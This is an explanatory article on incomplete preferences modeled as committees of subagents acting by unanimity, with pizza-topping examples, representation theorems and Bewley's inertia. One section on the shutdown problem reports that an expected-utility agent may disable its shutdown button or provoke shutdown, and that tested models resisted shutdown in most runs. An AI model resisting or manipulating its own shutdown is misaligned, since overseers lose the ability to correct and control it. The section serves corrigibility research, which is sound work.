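# Committees of subagents that act only by unanimous agreement, as a model of agents with incomplete preferences

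## Preferences with gaps and decisions by unanimity

Decision theory usually assumes that an agent's ranking of its options is complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has some pairs of options for which neither is true. It doesn't prefer either option, but it also isn't indifferent between them, as it would be between two copies of the same book. Many people are in this position when they compare two careers or two cities to live in.

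An agent with incomplete preferences can be modeled as a committee of subagents. Each subagent has a complete ranking of its own, and the agent changes course only when all of them agree. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) proposed this model as an alternative to the common view that any system that does not waste resources must be maximizing a single quantity. The model later became important in AI safety, where some researchers hope that an agent with incomplete preferences would be easier to switch off than one with complete preferences.

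### Indifference and gaps

An agent weakly prefers *X* to *Y* when it ranks *X* at least as high as *Y*. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines the other relations in terms of weak preference. An agent strictly prefers, or simply prefers, *X* to *Y* when it weakly prefers *X* to *Y* but not *Y* to *X*. It is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them when it weakly prefers neither to the other.

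An agent prefers neither option both when it is indifferent between them and when it has a preference gap. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. A traveller who is indifferent between two identical train tickets will prefer one if its price drops by a pound. This must happen if the traveller's preferences are transitive, meaning that if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*. Suppose an agent is indifferent between *X* and *Y*, and *Y+* is an improved version of *Y*. Since *Y+* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *X*, *Y+* is at least as good as *X*. If *X* were also at least as good as *Y+*, then *Y* would be at least as good as *Y+*, and *Y+* would not be an improvement. So the agent must prefer *Y+* to *X*.

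A preference gap can remain even when one of the options is improved. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with the chips to mint without.

If an agent still has no preference between two options after one of them is improved, it has a gap between them. If the improvement does produce a preference, there may still be a gap, because a smaller change might have left the agent undecided. Thornley's ice-cream eater, for example, would choose pistachio if somebody put raisins in the mint. A gap like this is local, meaning that a large enough change to an option produces a preference. A gap is global if no improvement or worsening of either option, however large, ever does so. Human gaps are presumably mostly local, while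 the agents that Thornley wants to build have global ones.

### The pizza table

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example that can illustrate the rest of the theory. John Wentworth and David Lorell have to agree on one pizza. Cheese is the default, which they get if they don't agree on anything else. They value the toppings as follows.

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
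|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Each row is a utility function, which gives every option a number. The person prefers whichever option has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters for choices between toppings, so David would make the same choices if all his numbers were ten times as large.

John and David can be seen as the subagents of one larger agent, the committee. A change is a unanimous improvement, or Pareto improvement, if it makes at least one subagent better off and none worse off. Under the veto rule, the committee leaves its current option only for a unanimous improvement. Neither man gives two toppings the same number, so in this example every unanimous improvement makes both better off.

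Going from mushroom to pepperoni raises David from 1 to 2 and John from 2 to 3, so the committee accepts. Going from mushroom to anchovy raises David from 1 to 3 but lowers John from 2 to 1, so John vetoes it. David vetoes the reverse change because he would drop from 3 to 1. The next table gives the result for every starting point. Both men veto any change not listed there.

| Current topping | Changes that both accept | Changes that one man vetoes |
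|---|---|---|
| Cheese | mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy, sausage | none |
| Mushroom | pepperoni, sausage | anchovy (John) |
| Pepperoni | sausage | anchovy (John) |
| Anchovy | sausage | mushroom (David), pepperoni (David) |
| Sausage | none | none |

The five toppings make ten pairs. The committee ranks eight of them and has gaps in the other two, anchovy with mushroom and anchovy with pepperoni. A graph of its preferences, with arrows pointing from worse to better, has two routes from cheese to sausage: cheese → mushroom → pepperoni → sausage and cheese → anchovy → sausage. The committee prefers one topping to another exactly when the first can be reached from the second by following the arrows, and no arrows lead between anchovy and either mushroom or pepperoni. One can also plot each topping with David's utility on the horizontal axis and John's on the vertical. Any move up and to the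 right is a unanimous improvement, but a move from anchovy to pepperoni goes up and to the left because it lowers David's utility.

In Wentworth and Lorell's set-up, the pair start with cheese and receive a few random offers, say three, each to swap their current pizza for another. Their final pizza can depend on the order of the offers. If mushroom comes first, then anchovy, then pepperoni, they take the mushroom, refuse the anchovy and finish with pepperoni. If the order is anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni, they take the anchovy and then David blocks the other two. John ends with 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, though his tastes and David's are the same in both.

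This depends on reading a gap as a reason to stay put. Wentworth distinguishes staying put from indifference, since an indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps cost nothing. In Thornley's 2025 paper, an agent that lacks a preference instead chooses at random. He objects to the status quo reading because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. The pizza example shows how this can be a problem. Suppose John and David have cheese and the waiter offers pepperoni and anchovy at the same time. They both prefer either one to cheese, but the veto rule gives no way to choose between the two.

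In that situation, the rule does exclude keeping the cheese. The economist Amartya Sen describes the relevant standard, maximality, in *Reason and Justice*. An option is maximal if the agent judges no available option to be better, and it is optimal, or best, only if it is at least as good as every other. Sen argues that reasoning about a choice can properly end with a maximal option even when no option is best. While sausage is on the menu, it is both maximal and best. If the kitchen runs out of sausage, pepperoni and anchovy are both maximal but neither is best, and mushroom is not maximal because the agent prefers pepperoni.

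Over a series of trades, choosing a maximal option each time can lead to a different outcome than following the veto rule. An agent that accepted a swap whenever it had a preference gap between two options might go from pepperoni to anchovy and then to mushroom, ending with something worse than it started with, which is a simple money pump. The veto rule prevents this by blocking the first swap.

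### Why one utility function is not enough

No single utility function can represent the committee's preferences. It would have to give equal numbers to options separated by a gap, because any difference would stand for a preference that the committee does not have. Anchovy would then have the same number as mushroom and the same number as pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni would have the same number as each other. But the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Like adding chocolate chips to the ice cream, replacing mushroom with pepperoni is an improvement that does not settle the comparison with anchovy.

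Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness: the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Where the pattern is absent, the usual description of an agent as a utility maximizer still mostly works despite gaps. Without pepperoni on the menu, the committee still has a gap between mushroom and anchovy, but utilities of 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom, 1 for anchovy and 2 for sausage fit all its preferences. The only behavior these utilities don't explain is the committee's refusal to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a utility maximizer that needs some small gain to trade would also refuse.

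A single utility function for the full menu requires a completion, which is a ranking that keeps every preference the committee already has and fills in the gaps. Ignoring ties, there are three completions, and they differ only in where they put anchovy. John's own order puts it below mushroom, David's puts it above pepperoni, and the third puts it between the two. Adding the two men's utilities gives the third order, with totals of 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage. Anchovy drops below mushroom if John's utilities count three times as much as David's, and rises above pepperoni if David's count three times as much as John's.

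So completing the preferences by adding John's and David's utilities requires a rate of exchange between what each man wants. The veto rule needs no such rate, which is much of its appeal, but it leaves some comparisons open. Theorems published from 1941 onwards show when a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking, as the two men's rows of numbers do here. Wentworth and Lorell argue, however, that John and David have reason to sign a contract that closes the gaps in the ranking.

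### The shutdown problem

Incomplete preferences entered AI safety through a toy problem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagined an AI system with a shutdown button and asked what utility function would make it behave well towards the button. In Thornley's 2024 statement of the shutdown problem, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Soares and colleagues also required that any further agents the system builds obey shutdown commands. They did not expect engineers to add such a button to real systems. They used it as a simple model of a larger difficulty, that an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by continuing to run. A weak system cannot act on that fact, but a capable one might disable the button or talk its operators out of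 pressing it.

Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious design can give an agent reason to prevent or provoke its own shutdown. That design joins two utility functions, one for the task, which applies if nobody presses the shutdown button, and one that rewards shutting down, which applies if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10, the designers value an obedient shutdown at 6, and the chance of a press is one half. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 8. If it can give up 1 unit of task value to fit a lock that cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so it fits the lock. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 14, the agent no longer gains from the lock, but it does gain from provoking a press. Giving up 1 unit of task value to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten brings 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.5, against 12 for doing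 nothing, so the agent might misbehave on purpose to get itself switched off.

With these numbers, neither trick is worthwhile for the agent as long as the value of shutdown lies between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows as the agent gives up less to use the tricks. If it gives up nothing, the range shrinks to the single value 10, where both outcomes are equally valuable. Soares and colleagues point to that balance as the way to remove the incentive in their simple case. Thornley, in the 2025 paper, calls it a knife edge. Any improvement in the agent's prospects under one outcome makes it prefer that outcome.

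How well this describes actual AI systems is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's theorems concern what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and that an agent with some regard for human wishes will take it into account. Thorstad also considers the experimental evidence weak. In the most thorough experiment he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and eliminated the behaviour by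 telling the models how to let themselves be shut down. This is fair evidence that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. It does less to undermine Thornley's proposal, which is meant for cases where training has failed to give the agent the regard for human wishes that Thorstad's argument relies on.

The theorems of Soares and colleagues and of Thornley both assume complete preferences. Under that assumption, an agent that does not care when it is switched off starts to care as soon as one of the outcomes gets slightly better. Thornley therefore proposed training agents to have a preferential gap between any two outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time. Such a gap can remain when one outcome gets slightly better, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to be shut down earlier or later.

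## Representing incomplete preferences by many utility functions, 1941 to 2011

John's and David's two rows of numbers reproduce every preference and both gaps of their committee, because the committee's preferences were derived from the two men's tastes. An observer of a real agent would instead have to start with the preferences and gaps and look for complete rankings that would produce them by unanimity. Between 1941 and 2011, mathematicians and economists worked out when such rankings exist, first for options with certain results and then for gambles.

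### Order dimension

A partial order is a transitive ranking that has no ties but may leave some pairs of options unranked. In a 1941 paper on partially ordered sets, Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved that every partial order is the intersection of its completions, so an agent with such preferences prefers A to B exactly when every completion ranks A above B. If an agent is indifferent between some options, one can treat them as a single option.

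For a finite set of options, the proof fills gaps one at a time. A gap between *x* and *y* can be filled by putting *x* above *y*. To keep the ranking transitive, everything at or above *x* must then go above everything at or below *y*. This cannot reverse an existing preference, because if the agent already preferred some option at or below *y* to some option at or above *x*, transitivity would make it prefer *y* to *x*, and there would have been no gap. Repeating the step until no gaps remain gives a completion with *x* above *y*, and starting with *y* above *x* gives one with the opposite order. The completions built this way for every gap all keep the agent's preferences, and for each gap at least two of them disagree, so the preferences they share are exactly the original partial order.

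The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of completions that will do this. For the pizza graph it is two. One is too few because a single ranking has no gaps, and two are enough because David's and John's own orders disagree only about the two pairs where the committee has gaps. The third completion, with anchovy in the middle, is redundant. A third diner with that order could join the committee without changing any of its decisions, because he would accept every change that both men accept.

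Some preferences need more subagents. For example, a diner choosing among all the pizzas one can make with ham, olives and onion might always like an extra topping but have no other preferences. He has a gap between ham alone and olives with onion, so some completion must rank ham alone higher. That completion ranks olives alone below olives with onion, which is below ham alone, which is below ham with onion. It therefore cannot also rank olives alone above ham with onion or, by a similar argument, onion alone above ham with olives. Each of these three comparisons needs its own completion, so the dimension is at least three. Three subagents are enough if each cares most about a different topping. With ten toppings, Wentworth's committee model would need ten subagents to describe the diner.

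### Aumann's single utility function

When outcomes are certain, numbering the places in any ranking of finitely many options produces a utility function. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the differences between utilities also matter. A lottery here is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. A lottery with equal chances of cheese and sausage is worth 2 to each man. The committee would swap it for pepperoni, which is worth 2 to David and 3 to John. If sausage were worth 10 to David, he would still rank the toppings in the same order, but the lottery would be worth 5 to him and he would veto the swap.

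In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the modern theory of choice among lotteries. They gave axioms under which an agent's preferences match the expected utilities of one function. One of these axioms was completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether this axiom is an appropriate idealization. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also mentioned the possibility of using several utilities at once, but did not develop it.

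*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) was the first systematic study of which results survive when the axiom is dropped. Aumann considered all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of people, but found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. In his example, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed, and is unwilling to name the exact chances at which the preference changes, which is not obviously a mistake.

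Aumann's theory still assigns the agent one utility function. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a lottery can have higher expected utility without being preferred. The sum of the two men's utilities is such a function, since it rises with every change that the committee prefers. But someone who saw only the sums would conclude that the committee prefers pepperoni to anchovy, when it has a preferential gap between them.

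Such a function can still be used to find a maximal option, because any option the agent preferred to the one with the highest number would have an even higher number. With sausage unavailable, the maximal toppings are pepperoni and anchovy. The plain sum is highest for pepperoni, and a sum that counts David three times is highest for anchovy. Maximizing a function of Aumann's kind therefore leads to choices that the preferences allow but do not require, and the preferences give no reason to use one such function rather than another.

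### The expected multi-utility theorem

Recovering the gaps as well requires a set of functions. Two are enough in the cocoa example. Both assign 0 to coffee and 1 to tea, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. The expected utility of the lottery is then the chance of tea. When that chance is below 0.4, both functions rank the cocoa higher, and when it is above 0.6, both rank the lottery higher. Between 0.4 and 0.6 they give opposite rankings, and the person has a gap.

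Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists under quite general conditions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, sets out the theorem and its axioms. Weak preference must satisfy the following:

- It is a preorder: the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself, and its weak preferences are transitive.
- It satisfies independence. The agent weakly prefers *p* to *q* exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of *p* and *r* to a mixture of *q* and *r*, for any third lottery *r* mixed in at the same rate on both sides.
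- It is continuous. If the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to its counterpart in another, and the two sequences converge to *p* and *q*, it weakly prefers *p* to *q*.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a set *U* of continuous utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers *p* to *q* exactly when

E_p[*u*] ≥ E_q[*u*] for every *u* in *U*,

where E_p[*u*] is the expected utility of *p* according to *u*. Completeness is not among the axioms. When it does hold, a single function is enough, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary one.

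The representation also distinguishes indifference from gaps. An agent is indifferent between two lotteries, *p* and *q*, when every function gives them the same expected utility. It has a gap when one function gives *p* a higher expected utility and another gives *q* a higher one. It strictly prefers *p* to *q* when at least one function gives *p* a higher expected utility and no function gives *q* a higher one. If each function is a subagent, this is the definition of a unanimous improvement.

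The proof is geometric. Moving from *q* to *p* shifts probability from some outcomes to others, and the shift, *p* − *q*, lists each outcome's gain or loss in probability. Independence implies that the agent's attitude to a move depends only on this shift. Suppose the agent weakly prefers *p* to *q*, and that moving from *q′* to *p′* makes the same shift. Then an even mixture of *p* and *q′* is the same as an even mixture of *q* and *p′*. By independence, the agent weakly prefers the mixture of *p* and *q′* to an even mixture of *q* and *q′*, so it also weakly prefers the mixture of *q* and *p′* to the mixture of *q* and *q′*. By independence again, it weakly prefers *p′* to *q′*.

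So the agent's preferences amount to a collection of acceptable shifts. Transitivity implies that two acceptable shifts in succession make an acceptable shift, and continuity implies that the collection includes its own boundary. Such a collection is a closed convex cone, a region that spreads out from a point without any dents. Every such region is the overlap of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat surface. Each half-space corresponds to a utility function and consists of the shifts that do not lower that function's expected value. The cocoa drinker's region is a wedge with two edges, so two functions suffice. With four or more outcomes the region can be round, and then no finite set of functions represents the preferences.

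Different sets *U* can represent the same preferences. Two sets do so exactly when closing each under multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding constants, adding functions together and taking limits gives the same set. The preferences therefore determine the whole collection of utility functions compatible with them, but not a particular list of subagents. For example, adding a third member to the pizza committee whose utilities are the sum of John's and David's, or counting David ten times, would not change any preference.

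A function in the set can also fail to reflect some strict preferences. The committee prefers pepperoni to the lottery between cheese and sausage, but David's function gives both 2. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, worked out which preferences can be represented by a compact set of functions that each preserve every strict preference. McCarthy and colleagues showed that if a representing set and a function of Aumann's kind both exist, some set with this property represents the same preferences, though it may not be compact. Such a set can be built by adding small multiples of Aumann's function to each of the others, using ever smaller multiples so that no new preferences appear. David would be replaced by a series of subagents with his tastes and a slight concern for John's, each of them better off whenever the committee makes a change it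 prefers.

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the exact continuity condition matters. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had left open whether their result holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes drawn from an infinite set. Leonetti adapted the continuity condition to this setting and showed that the result holds if the outcomes can be listed one after another, and otherwise fails for some preferences.

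For options without probabilities, the requirements are much lighter. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, describe them as "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions has to be finite. If the functions need not be continuous, every preorder has a representation. For each option *x*, define a function that gives 1 to everything the agent ranks at least as high as *x*, and 0 to everything else. If the agent weakly prefers *a* to *b*, then by transitivity every function that gives 1 to *b* also gives 1 to *a*, so no function gives *a* a lower number. Conversely, if no function gives *a* a lower number than *b*, then the function defined for *b*, which gives 1 to *b*, also gives 1 to *a*, so the agent weakly prefers *a* to *b*. On the pizza menu this method produces five subagents, one of whom is satisfied with mushroom, pepperoni or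 sausage and dissatisfied with anything else. Together they give the same preferences as John and David. So being able to describe an agent as a committee is weak evidence that it has corresponding parts inside it.

### Bewley's status quo

In all these cases the subagents agree about the probabilities and differ in what they want. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, considered the case where they want the same things but disagree about the probabilities. He started from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms give a closed convex set of probability functions for the states of the world, instead of a single one. The agent prefers one gamble to another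 if and only if the first has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set.

Suppose that someone's probabilities of rain tomorrow range from 0.3 to 0.6, and that a ticket pays £1 if it rains. They will buy the ticket for less than 30p and sell it for more than 60p, and at prices in between they prefer neither to buy nor to sell. Bewley had been puzzled that people who disagree rarely bet with each other outside casinos and race tracks. Ordinary theory predicts that they will bet all the time, because if two people each have a single probability of rain, say 0.45 and 0.65, both expect to gain by trading the ticket at 55p. Bewley's theory explains why bets are rare, because in it two people bet only if the lowest probability one assigns is above the highest the other assigns. Someone whose probabilities of rain run from 0.5 to 0.8 would not bet with the person whose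 range is 0.3 to 0.6.

Lacking a preference for buying does not by itself keep a person from buying. Bewley therefore added what he called the inertia assumption, that a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative they prefer. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, puts it as leaving the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff according to all the distributions. Except in how it treats ties, this is the veto rule for a committee that has the status quo as its default and one subagent for each probability distribution, all with the same utility function. Bewley requires every subagent to gain, whereas the veto rule allows some to be unaffected as long as none loses.

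Bewley treated inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. He kept it separate from a maximality assumption, under which people follow a plan that no other available plan beats under every probability function. Inertia then governs how they react to opportunities they did not foresee. If they accept one, it becomes the new status quo, so a series of surprise offers cannot lead them to something worse than what they started with.

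Opportunities that a person could have foreseen are harder to reconcile with inertia, as one of Bewley's examples shows. Someone expects an income of 3 or 5, thinks the chance of the lower income is between one in six and one in three, and borrows 2 to spend now. She ignores a small chance that an insurer will later offer her two units of income in the bad case for one in the good case. When the offer comes, insurance looks worthwhile if the chance of the lower income is one in three but not if it is one in six, so inertia makes her decline. Yet however small the chance of the offer, planning from the start to borrow slightly more and take some insurance if it was offered would have given her a higher expected utility on all her probabilities. Bewley proved that a plan can combine inertia with maximality when new opportunities are independent of the rest of a person's affairs. For other cases,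 he noted that nobody can plan for everything and argued that a sensible person with limited foresight might well change plans only for a clear improvement.

### Preferring and choosing

Given an agent's set of functions, the theorems of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok and of Bewley determine what it prefers, but not what it does when it has no preference. Bewley stressed that, in his theory, one cannot predict decisions from preferences. Two people with the same preferences and the same status quo can make different choices from the same menu, and afterwards neither would want to switch to the other's choice. He did not regard this as irrational. In his view, a rational person acts on the preferences they have, but need not have a preference behind everything they do.

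Inertia can settle the choices that unanimity leaves open, and so can choosing at random, as in Thornley's 2025 paper. Danan's *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022) proposes a third method for societies that have to weigh the interests of individuals. Unanimity is coherent in the sense that it satisfies independence, but it often gives no guidance. Danan's two-stage procedure follows unanimity where it can and otherwise uses a complete ranking that violates independence, such as one that judges each option by the utility of whoever does worst under it.

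Among the pizzas without sausage, this fallback would choose pepperoni, whose lower score is 2, over anchovy, whose lower score is 1. But the choice depends on how David's utilities are scaled relative to the other man's. Dividing David's utilities by four changes the lower scores to 0.5 for pepperoni and 0.75 for anchovy, so the fallback chooses anchovy. The committee's preferences are the same under both scales, so they don't determine which one to use.

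A common objection to unanimity is that it ignores most of the information in the set of functions. Suppose a change raises expected value by a million pounds on nearly every function and lowers it by a penny on one. Unanimity gives a preferential gap, as it would if the functions were evenly split. Trivial evidence that removes the penny loss turns the gap into a full preference. Critics find both results implausible, and some propose that preference should come in degrees, for example by comparing the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value.

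There is a good reply to this objection when the functions represent different tastes. The uniqueness result shows that the number of functions on each side and the size of their disagreement are not facts about the agent's preferences, so requiring unanimity loses no information about those preferences. The reply is weaker for Bewley's agents. Their functions share one scale, and the ends of a gamble's range are the prices at which the agent would buy and sell it, so the difference between a penny and a million pounds is a fact about the agent's preferences.

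Even so, ranking gambles by the midpoints of their ranges conflicts with independence. Suppose that, on three probability functions, gamble *A* has expected values of 4, 0 and 0, and gamble *B* has 1 on each. The midpoints are 2 and 1, which favours *A*. Now add to both a side bet worth 0, 4 and 0. The midpoint for *A* is still 2, but for *B* it rises to 3, so the ranking reverses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that any rule that fills every gap while keeping the agent's preferences, independence and continuity must rank gambles by a single function that the preferences already allow. The pizza committee would therefore again need a rate of exchange between the two men, which is the central issue in the later dispute over contracts between subagents.

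## 2019: any acyclic preference as a committee with vetoes

John Wentworth came to the committee model by asking which agents can be exploited. Coherence theorems are a family of arguments that a system either behaves as if it maximized a utility function or wastes resources. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that systems with preferential gaps are an exception.

### From cycles to vetoes

Suppose a diner prefers mushroom to anchovy, pepperoni to mushroom and anchovy to pepperoni, and will pay a penny for any swap to something he prefers. Starting with anchovy, he pays to swap to mushroom, then to pepperoni, then back to anchovy, and has lost three pence. Wentworth calls preferences consistent when their graph has no such cycle.

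If a finite graph has no cycles, one can line up the options so that every arrow points forward. At least one option has no arrow leading into it, because otherwise one could follow arrows backwards forever, which in a finite graph would mean there is a cycle. That option goes first, and repeating the step on the remaining options fills the rest of the line. Each option's place in the line is then a utility of the kind Aumann studied.

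Wentworth's example has four pizzas: cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, and one with both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese and both toppings to one, but has no preference between mushroom and pepperoni. Wentworth points out that the agent may simply prefer to keep whichever of those two it has. In that case, there is no hidden preference for an observer to discover, even though a complete ranking could put either one ahead of the other.

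A committee of two behaves like this if one member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Both members accept a move from cheese to either topping, and from either topping to the two together. One of them vetoes any swap between mushroom and pepperoni. For larger graphs, Wentworth relied on order dimension, with one subagent for each completion the graph needs. Nobody can money-pump such a committee, because each accepted change raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's. The total always rises, so the committee never returns to an option it has left.

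This result requires preferences to be transitive as well as acyclic. Suppose someone will move her savings from a bank account into bonds, and from bonds into shares, but refuses to move them straight from the account into shares. Her choices contain no cycle, but no committee with vetoes would make them, because if neither step leaves any member worse off, moving directly from the account to shares doesn't either. Wentworth's definition rules out this case, since in his graphs an agent prefers one option to another whenever a path of arrows leads from the second to the first.

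### Hidden state

Some preferences depend on how the agent got where it is. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. With one node for each city, the graph has a cycle, because arrows run in both directions between Boston and New York. Wentworth removes the cycle by splitting each city's node according to where the traveller came from. The traveller's memory is then a hidden state, an internal variable that affects choices but isn't visible to an observer who sees only the city.

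Two subagents reproduce these preferences, for instance with the following utilities.

| State | Subagent favouring Washington trips | Subagent favouring Philadelphia trips |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from Washington | 3 | 1 |
| New York, from Washington | 4 | 2 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 1 | 3 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 2 | 4 |

Both subagents accept the move to New York on a trip from Washington and the move to Boston on a trip from Philadelphia. They disagree about every pair of states with different starting points, but this never blocks an offer, since no offer can change where the traveller came from. Splitting states in this way also lets a committee represent the cautious saver, if shares bought with bonds and shares bought with money from the bank account count as different options.

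Taken too far, the method makes any behavior consistent. If every option is labeled with its full history, no graph can contain a cycle, because histories only get longer. Even the diner who paid three pence to get back to anchovy becomes consistent, since anchovy after one lap is a different state from anchovy at the start. Some readers worried that a theorem able to represent everything would be uninformative. Wentworth replied that acyclicity is a demanding condition, and compared it to a property of electric fields, in which moving an electron between two points takes the same energy by every route. Most conceivable fields lack this property. The reply holds if the list of states is fixed in advance, but fails if one may add states until the cycles vanish. A claim about hidden state therefore needs independent evidence that the state exists.

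Another test case is a diner who always prefers toppings he hasn't tried to those he has. The states have to record his current topping and all the ones he has tried, so ten toppings require 5,120 states. A committee can represent his preferences over these states, but Wentworth thought it better to model him as someone who learns from each pizza.

The argument in *Why Subagents?* covers only options with certain results, so it does not extend to learning, which involves probabilities. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty, an inexploitable system with path-dependent preferences could be represented by a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities that it updates on evidence, but he had not started on a proof. Theorems by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok and by Bewley already gave parts of the answer, but neither deals with hidden state.

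### A market with no utility function

Wentworth recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* that he first became interested in what utility function the world's financial markets have. Markets are hard to exploit because traders quickly take any easy profit, but he concluded that a market in general has no utility function, since the distribution of wealth among its traders is hidden state.

Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms in a two-person market. Alice ranks her holdings by peppers² × mushrooms, and Bob ranks his by peppers × mushrooms². Alice starts with 50 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob starts with 20 peppers and 50 mushrooms. Before they can trade, one of them unexpectedly receives another 30 peppers and 30 mushrooms.

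| Who gets the windfall | Alice then has | Bob then has | Value of a mushroom to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 0.8 peppers |
| Bob | 50 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1.25 peppers |

The market holds 100 of each vegetable in both cases, and the traders have nothing to gain by trading with each other because they agree on what a mushroom is worth. Now an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice had the windfall, the market accepts, since she could make the swap and raise her score from 320,000 to 321,489. If Bob had it, the market refuses, since his score would fall from 320,000 to 318,291 and Alice's would fall too. A utility function of the market's total holdings can't represent both choices, because it would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms above 100 of each in one case but not in the other.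 Yet no series of trades that both traders accept can leave the market with less of both goods.

When Alice is the richer trader, the market behaves like a single agent that adds the logarithms of the two scores, counting Alice's twice. When Bob is richer, it counts his twice. Wealth therefore sets the trade-off between the scores, which the veto rule leaves open. Economists call such an agent a representative agent. Jackson and Yariv's *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2015) shows that an agent whose preferences are a weighted average of the population's utilities exists only if those utilities are linear in what each person receives, and Alice's and Bob's are not. The theorem does not settle whether a market could have a utility function of some other form. Economists can construct a representative agent when markets are complete, which roughly means that people can insure in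 advance against every contingency. But according to *Lecture 0*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, the distribution of wealth can influence the aggregate outcome even then.

Nate Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, thought that Wentworth was looking at the wrong options. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, he reconstructs a conversation in which he argued that we should expect a market to have preferences about who owns what, not about totals. If each option specifies who owns what, wealth is no longer hidden. Wentworth answered that the preferences would still have gaps. A market will refuse a deal in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and also one in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms, although taking both would leave Alice two peppers better off and Bob where he started. Both men have a point, because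 the same market has preferences that change with its history if one looks only at totals, and fixed preferences with gaps if one looks at ownership. Soares went on to argue that capable traders would find a way to take both deals, which later changed Wentworth's mind.

Soares also noted that his example depended on traders starting with unequal wealth, much as the one above depends on a windfall. He had heard that the hidden state need not come from differences in starting wealth when utilities are not logarithmic, but he had not constructed an example. The source of the hidden state matters because Wentworth's claim is about the path of the market itself.

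### How many subagents

Finitely many subagents are enough for any finite set of options, but the number can be large. *The Dimension of Random Ordered Sets* (Erdos, Kierstead and Trotter, 1991) cites Hiraguchi's proof that the number needed never exceeds half the number of options when there are at least four. The diner who always likes an extra topping reaches that limit when his 20 options are the ten pizzas with one topping and the ten that lack just one, because he then needs ten subagents.

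Erdős and colleagues proved that almost all partial orders on *n* options need close to *n*/4 subagents when *n* is large. That would make the model unworkable if the options were complete states of the world. A system of *N* parts with two possible states each has 2^*N* configurations, so a typical partial order on them would need far more subagents than the system has parts.

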